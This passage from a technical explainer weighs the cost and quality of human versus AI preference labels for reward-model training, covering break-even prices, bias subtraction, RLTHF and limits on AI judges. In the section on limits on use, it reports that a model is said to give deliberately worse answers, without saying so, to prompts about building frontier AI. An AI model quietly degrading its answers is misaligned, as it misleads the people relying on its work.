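human price / AI price > ((1 − 2ε_human) / (1 − 2ε_AI))².

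Suppose that people are wrong on 25% of pairs and that their labels cost 11 times as much as AI labels. The right-hand side equals 11 when 1 − 2ε_AI is 0.5/√11, or about 0.15, so AI labels are the better buy as long as fewer than about 42% of them are wrong.

A developer can't observe these error rates directly, but can measure agreement. If the two sources make independent mistakes, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2ε_human)(1 − 2ε_AI).

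If people mislabel 25% of pairs, two people agree on 62.5% of them, close to the 63% reported for Anthropic's helpfulness data. An AI labeller at the 42% error limit would agree with a person on 54%. The table applies the same calculation to the prices above.

| Labeller | Human price / AI price | Highest AI error rate | Agreement with a person at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 61 tokens | 3,000 | 49.5% | 50.2% |
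| GPT-4 in 2023, 61 tokens | 11 | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2,000 tokens | 3.9 | 37% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 20,000 tokens | 0.42 | 11% | 69% |

The PaLM 2 labeller's choices matched people's on 69% of the helpfulness pairs, so it would easily pass the first three tests. If we count only random error, human labels are almost never the better buy at these prices.

The first row is unrealistic. No one would train on labels that are nearly random, and matching 10,000 human labels with AI labels that are wrong 49.5% of the time would take about 30 million pairs, each with its own prompt and two answers. If producing a pair costs just one cent, including that cost lowers the price ratio from 3,000 to about 66. Once labels are this cheap, a developer spends mostly on prompts and answers, so further cuts in the price of labels hardly matter.

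By the same rule, a developer would do better to buy more cheap labels than to pay for longer reasoning. Longer reasoning raised o3-mini's score on JudgeBench from 74.8% to 86.2%. If its errors were random, each high-effort label would be worth only about 2.1 low-effort ones, but in the price table, going from 61 to 2,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 multiplies the cost by more than nine. The good argument for a stronger labeller is that it may remove mistakes that extra labels can't average out.

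### When the errors lean one way

The rule fails for systematic errors because collecting more labels does not reduce them. Suppose we are again estimating how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and the true figure is near 50%. If the human labellers are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter, the expected squared error with n human labels is about 0.25/n. With n AI labels that have a bias of b, it is about b² + 0.25/n.

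Now give each source the same budget, B. Each can buy B divided by its price in labels. Setting the two errors equal gives

B = 0.25 × (human price − AI price) / b².

AI labels give the better estimate only below this budget. The threshold is about $380 if a human label costs $0.67, an AI label costs $0.06, and the AI labels have a bias of two percentage points. It would rise only to about $420 if the AI labels were free, whereas halving their bias would quadruple it. In the earlier example, where the labeller chose the longer answer 72% of the time when people had no preference, about five human labels would give as good an estimate as an unlimited number of AI labels.

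These sums are for one preference measured in isolation. A reward model has to learn many preferences at once, from answers that differ in several ways, so real thresholds could be far higher than a few hundred dollars. AI labels should still look best for a small budget or a rough first version, and their advantage should still shrink as the developer asks for more precision.

Human labels can be biased too. Lambert warns that annotators can give too much weight to the beginning of an answer and favour long, heavily formatted or flattering text. If the paid annotators' preferences differ from the intended users' as much as the AI labeller's do, buying human labels gains nothing. Few developers have measured how far either source is from those users.

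Even labels that cost almost nothing are a poor buy if training on them barely helps. In the Skywork experiments, for example, public pairs that only AI models had checked brought hardly any improvement.

### What the extra volume is worth

At the 2023 prices, $5,500 bought either 92,000 AI labels or about 8,200 human ones. If the labels are equally good, the larger set raises the limit on the policy's gain under the square-root-of-log law by only 12% when every label carries over to other prompts, and by 21% when one in a hundred does. Eleven times as much data adds about 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on Anthropic's 2022 curve for helpfulness pairs.

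In *JudgeLM*, Zhu and colleagues trained a 33-billion-parameter judge on different numbers of GPT-4's judgements and measured how often it then agreed with GPT-4. With 3,500 judgements, which cost about $140 at the average price per judgement, agreement was 85.4%. Using all 100,000 cost about $3,860 more and raised agreement by less than five points, to 90.1%.

A fair amount of this spending may also be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues' reward model for summaries levelled off after about 5,000 AI labels, which would have cost $300. The remaining 87,000 would have cost about $5,200.

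The break-even rule holds despite diminishing returns, because when errors are random, the source that supplies more usable information per dollar still gives the better model. But diminishing returns make the difference between the models smaller. An elevenfold advantage in volume may raise accuracy by only a few points, and a labeller's bias can easily cancel that gain.

### Speed and relabelling

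AI labels arrive much sooner than human labels. The 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, or in 50 minutes when it also wrote out its reasons. At those rates, 92,000 pairs would take about 55 minutes without reasons or 15 hours with them. People spending two minutes on each pair would need about 3,000 hours of work. A frontier model at its highest effort could take longer than a person to judge one pair, but a developer can run many requests at once.

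Human labels are slow mostly because of how the work is organised. Lambert reports that buyers have to book high-demand work such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week of delivery. If the policy changes during that time, some of the labels will describe answers that it no longer writes. The online method of Asghari and colleagues updates after every 64 labels, so weekly deliveries could not support it, and a developer would need annotators working alongside the training run. Faster labelling lets a developer label pairs of answers from the current policy.

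AI labels also make it cheap to change the labelling criteria. Suppose a developer decides halfway through a project that answers should be shorter. Paying people to relabel the 92,000 summary pairs would cost another $61,600 at the 2023 price, and they would need new instructions and a period of calibration. Relabelling with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $21 and require changing only the prompt. Checking the new prompt against 500 human labels at $0.67 each would cost $335, more than the AI relabelling itself.

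Developers who label data with a provider's model may have to relabel it if the provider changes or retires the model, which isn't a risk with human labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that providers change the models behind their services, which can make earlier judgements impossible to reproduce. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and models customized there will stay available only until the company retires their base models. A developer who tuned a judge on that platform would eventually have to build another, and its labels might not match the old ones. Using a judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

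### Limits on use

A provider's terms of use may rule out the cheapest suitable labeller. OpenAI's 2023 terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's had a similar clause. A preference label is an output, even if it is only the digit 1 or 2, so a company training a rival assistant would need legal advice or permission before using such labels. The restriction may not apply to a company training a model for its own narrow purpose, depending on how the current terms define competition.

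Providers can also enforce limits through the model's responses. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the 2026 release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model does not respond to prompts related to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and gives worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. A plain request to compare two summaries might not trigger either safeguard. But a developer planning to buy a hundred thousand labels should first test for both refusals and worse answers, since worse answers would be harder to notice.

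Developers who use open-weight models don't depend on a provider's service, though some of these models have their own licence conditions. Human labels have restrictions too. Lambert notes that vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data. That clause could rule out a purchase at any price for a developer who intends to publish a dataset or a model.

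## How should a budget be split between human and AI labels?

In a direct test at Google, adding AI labels to a set of human labels brought no improvement. Two other designs look better. A developer can have people label the pairs that the AI labeller probably got wrong, or use a random sample of human labels to measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. At late-2026 prices, a developer using either design would spend almost all the money on people, although AI would supply almost all the labels.

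### Why simple pooling gained nothing

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both human and AI labels. The resulting policy won 71% of comparisons with the supervised baseline, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. People liked the two policies about equally in a direct comparison. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 61% and 67%.

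Even with perfect labels, a benefit would have been hard to detect in this experiment. Doubling a dataset typically adds about one point of reward model accuracy, which is too little to show up reliably in a win rate. It is also unclear whether the AI labelled new pairs or pairs people had already labelled. If it labelled the same pairs, it added a second label to each but no new text.

Random mistakes in the AI labels are an unlikely explanation. Suppose a developer adds one AI label for every human label and counts them equally. If all mistakes are random, the mixture carries more information than the human labels alone whenever

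1 − 2ε_AI > 0.41 × (1 − 2ε_human),

where ε is the share of wrong labels. If people are wrong on 25% of pairs, AI labels help as long as fewer than about 40% of them are wrong. The PaLM 2 labeller was almost certainly better than that.

Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem, because pooling dilutes a bias without removing it. The AI labeller in the earlier example picks the longer answer 72% of the time when people have no preference. For these comparisons, the longer answer is preferred in 61% of the labels in an equal mixture of human and AI labels. With ten AI labels for each human one, the figure is 70%, so buying more of the cheap labels brings the mixture closer to the AI labeller's bias.

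Lee and colleagues suggest two designs they did not try. One is to collect far more AI labels than human ones, which would worsen this dilution unless the developer also corrects the bias. The other is to train a policy on AI labels and then have people compare its answers. This seems more promising, because the human labels would then apply to answers the improved policy produces.

### Sending people the doubtful pairs

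The simplest way to split the labeling is by subject. Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. A developer could also have people label questions that depend on obscure facts, where longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, choose pair by pair instead. Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
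2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The score of GPT-4o's preferred answer minus the score of the other shows how well each label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap suggests a mistake.
3. If the gap is strongly negative, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from the edge of that group.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. Many of the doubtful AI labels stay out at first, and more of them return in later rounds.
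5. After the last round, the reward model relabels the whole dataset.

To save human effort, the researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter per round, so after six rounds they had labelled 24% of it, or 6% of the full dataset. That is about 9,700 of Anthropic's 161,000 dialogue pairs. For the summary dataset, they labelled 7%, or about 6,500 of the 93,000 pairs.

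The table shows the percentage of the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to the supervised baseline's. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

| Labels used to train the policy | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF, with human labels on 6–7% of pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
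| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Random checking does little because it finds few mistakes. GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the dialogue pairs, so checking a random 6% would correct about 1.5 mistakes per 100 pairs. Even if every human label corrected a mistake, there would be only six corrections per 100 pairs. But accuracy rose about 15 points, from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model, so the reward model must have applied what it learned from the corrections to similar pairs.

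How the reward model uses the human labels matters as much as which pairs people see. In tests that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on dialogue rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. When the researchers stopped giving human labels extra weight and kept the doubtful AI labels in the training data, accuracy reached only 75.8%, hardly better than with no human labels (75.7%). Pooling failed in a similar way at Google.

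The choice of AI labeller mattered much less. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on dialogue and 5.6 points behind on summaries, but the difference almost disappeared once people had labelled 10% of the pairs. Collecting the human labels in rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points over collecting them all at once. Very small batches brought no clear benefit, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches.

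The 6–7% figure needs a large qualification, because the study took its human labels from existing datasets and altered many of them. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its predictions (25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels). This made the labels much more consistent than real people's labels are. Accuracy near 90% would be impossible with ordinary labels, since even a perfect labeller would match one person's choices only about 75% to 85% of the time.

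The researchers made the change because wrong human labels tend to end up among the doubtful pairs, which this method relies on people to settle. The reversed labels also produced better policies than the originals, with win rates of 55.7% against 51.0% on dialogue. But a developer who buys new labels will get inconsistent ones. Asking three people about each doubtful pair would make the labels more consistent and raise the human effort to around 20% of full labelling.

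Targeting can also miss a consistent bias. If an AI labeller nearly always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too. The labeller's mistakes then have large reward gaps, which are treated as confident, so people never see those pairs. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues show people a few of the most confident pairs, less than 0.1% of the dataset, before the first round. This would expose a badly wrong prompt but could easily miss a moderate bias.

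### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use human labels to estimate how far the AI labels lean. The AI labeller also judges the pairs that people have labelled, so each of those pairs has two labels. The DPO loss then becomes

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the human-labelled pairs.

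If the two labels agree, the part in brackets is zero. The weight w matters when different models wrote the two sets of answers. If the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs is twice as likely to write each answer as the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs, w is 4. The researchers estimate w with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of pairs.

The same subtraction works for a single preference. Suppose an AI labeller picks the longer answer in 72% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, it picks the longer answer 71% of the time and people pick it 49% of the time. The AI's estimated bias is therefore 22 points, and the corrected figure is 72 − 22 = 50%. Pooling all the labels would give 71%.

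The proof that this works for DPO makes several assumptions:

- Human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy is flexible enough to represent them.
- Both sets of pairs use the same kinds of prompts.
- The models behind the human-labelled pairs could also have written the answers in the AI-labelled set.
- The human-labelled pairs are independent draws, not pairs that someone picked for being difficult.

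The last assumption means a developer cannot simply reuse the human labels from RLTHF. Those labels come from pairs that the AI labeller gets wrong unusually often, so they would make its bias look much larger than it is.

In the more favourable version of the proof, the error due to the human sample grows with √(d/n), where d is the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement therefore halves the number of human labels needed for the same error. Adding AI labels does not reduce this part of the error.

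When the human and AI labels for a pair disagree, the correction also rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers in favour of the human's choice, however large the gap already is. In ordinary DPO, the pressure to widen the gap fades as it grows. The theory assumes bounded rewards, but a large model trained for too long could overfit to the few hundred disputed pairs.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with clean labels on 20% of the pairs. The table gives win rates in per cent against the supervised baseline for film reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the other two tasks.

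| Task and judge | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | Clean labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

Correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between mixed and clean labels. The dialogue results are the least certain, with a margin of error of 1.9 points on each figure.

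Correction also needed fewer clean labels than mixing. On summaries, with Haiku as judge, correction with clean labels on 10% of the pairs (about 1,500) gave a win rate of 73.4%, while mixing with clean labels on 30% gave 72.5%. With GPT-6 Luna as judge, the two were nearly tied at 72.5% and 72.9%. With clean labels on only 5% of the pairs, correction still raised the win rate by 2.4 points with Haiku as judge, but by only 0.4 with Luna.

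These results are encouraging, but the experiments were rather artificial. AI models supplied the clean labels in place of people, and on two tasks the model that supplied them was also one of the judges. The researchers deliberately made the AI labellers favour the first answer, longer answers or their own style, until they agreed with the clean labels only 63% to 67% of the time. A good current labeller would probably have less bias to correct. The main comparisons also don't include a policy trained only on the clean 20%, so they show that correcting the biased labels works better than mixing them with the clean ones, but not that adding the biased labels improved on using the clean ones alone.

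A second version of the method builds on IPO, a relative of DPO. On summaries, its win rate was 69.8% with Haiku as the judge, compared with 65.6% for IPO trained on mixed labels, but it came slightly behind IPO with Luna as the judge. Adding a term for the human labels to the objective raised its win rates to 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with Luna. Xia and colleagues point out that this term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from the weaker penalty.

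### The limit on what correction can save

Correction still depends on the human sample, however many AI labels a developer adds. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much this restricts the savings when an AI judge evaluates a model. Their developer wants to know the model's average score, such as the share of its answers that are right, and has a few true labels and any number of AI verdicts. An unbiased estimate can be at most as precise as one based on

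1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many true labels, where ρ is the correlation between the true labels and the AI verdicts. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it is judging, but no more than half the time, ρ² is at most 0.5. The AI verdicts can then at best double the value of the true labels, which saves half of them.

Suppose a new model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and a judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. In a favourable case, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers but also flags 10 right ones, so a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 true labels plus unlimited verdicts are worth 1,800 true labels.

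A judge can agree with the truth often and still save nothing. In this example, a judge that approved every answer would be right 90% of the time but no help. A judge that is better than the model can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, on which experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain was below a factor of two except when the strongest judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the judge is relative to the model.

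The factor of two applies to evaluation and does not carry over directly to training. In a preference dataset, the first answer wins about half the time. Any useful labeller agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem's condition fails. But the formula with ρ still applies when measuring a single preference, such as whether people favour longer answers. If people are evenly split and the labeller errs equally often in each direction, ρ equals 2 × agreement − 1.

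| Agreement between AI and human labels | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth with unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|
| 69% | 1,170 |
| 78% | 1,460 |
| 85% | 1,960 |
| 90% | 2,780 |

The first two rows match the PaLM 2 labeller's agreement on helpful dialogue and on confident pairs of summaries. The last row may be unattainable with ordinary human labels, because even a perfect labeller would give a factor of only about two if two people agree 75% of the time, and about 1.35 if they agree 63%.

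The theorem's limit applies to unbiased estimates, but a reward model can tolerate a small bias. It can also apply a correction from one pair to many similar ones, as happened in RLTHF. Training might therefore need far fewer human labels than these figures suggest, but nobody has proved a comparable limit for training.

### Combining targeting with correction

Targeting and correction seem to need different human labels, since one wants difficult pairs and the other wants random ones. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, offer a way to combine them. They study a slightly different problem, in which two AI models predict a value for each item, such as how polite a request is. A developer can pay a person to say which prediction is closer, or pay more for the true value. If a comparison costs 1 and a true value costs c, the budget B requires

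c × number of true values + number of comparisons ≤ B.

If a true value costs 5 and a comparison costs 1, a developer with a budget of 1,000 could buy 200 true values, or 100 true values and 500 comparisons. Dong and colleagues show that some true values are always necessary, because without them the estimate stays wrong however much data the developer collects. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

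Dong and colleagues' method starts with a small set of items that have every kind of label. It uses this set to work out, for each kind of item, what the probabilities of buying a true value, a comparison or nothing should be to make the final estimate as precise as possible. It then uses those probabilities to choose at random what to buy for each item. Because the developer knows each item's chance of selection, the estimate can compensate for it. If difficult items have a 50% chance of a human label and easy ones a 5% chance, each label on a difficult item counts twice and each label on an easy one counts 20 times. They prove that no other method of this kind gives a more precise estimate in the long run.

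The same weighting could let a developer measure an AI labeller's bias from targeted human labels, although Dong and colleagues estimate a statistic rather than train a policy. The best allocation would favour difficult pairs only mildly. Suppose the AI labeller is wrong on 40% of the hardest fifth of pairs and on 5% of the rest, always in the same direction. 1,000 human labels would measure the average bias most precisely if about 360 went to the difficult pairs and 640 to the rest, by a standard result from survey sampling. Matching that precision with randomly chosen pairs would take about 1,420 labels. If the aim were to correct individual labels, nearly all 1,000 should go to the difficult pairs.

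### What $1,000 buys

A rough calculation of how precisely $1,000 can measure what people want shows how prices affect the split. It uses the earlier example of the labeller that picks the longer answer 72% of the time. The correction plans use the split with the smallest error, and in them the AI also labels the pairs that people label.

| Plan | Human labels | Other pairs with AI labels | Typical error |
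|---|---|---|---|
| People only, at $0.67 | 1,490 | 0 | 1.3 points |
| AI only, at Claude Haiku 5.5 prices | 0 | 4.3 million | 22 points |
| Correction, at 2023 GPT-4 prices | 1,050 | 3,950 | 1.5 points |
| Correction, at Claude Haiku 5.5 prices | 1,460 | 86,000 | 1.1 points |

At 2023 prices, this simple correction was slightly worse than spending the whole budget on human labels. At current prices it is better, and the best split spends 98% of the budget on human labels, which cover less than 2% of the pairs. The calculation leaves out the cost of producing the pairs. If each pair costs one cent to produce, the error in the last row rises to about 1.2 points and the human share of the budget falls to about 88%.

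RLTHF would split the budget in much the same way. At these prices, its 9,700 human labels for dialogue would cost about $6,500, and AI labels for all 161,000 pairs would cost about $37. AI labels for all the remaining pairs add very little to the bill, so the practical decision is how many human labels to buy.

A real labeller is unlikely to have a length bias as large as 22 points, and a smaller bias would make correction more worthwhile. The error figures also cover only one preference, so they do not predict how good a policy would be.

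### What open recipes do

Several recent open projects have relied on AI for the preference stage. GPT-4o scored the answers for Tülu 3. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 paired answers from a large model with answers from a small one and always treated the large model's as better, so they needed no judge.

Two other projects gave people a larger role. In Constitutional AI, about 43% of the pairs had human labels. The Skywork researchers had people check a small set of pairs and left the rest to AI judges and reward models. Their pipeline is the closest of these to RLTHF, because it is also designed to find pairs that are difficult for the reward model.

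Lambert thinks no book could give an exact RLHF recipe for a specific need, and these projects differ too much in their aims for one mix to suit them all. A developer who follows an AI-only recipe can still check it cheaply by having people label 500 randomly chosen pairs. This would measure the difference between the AI labeller's preference for longer answers and people's to within about four percentage points.
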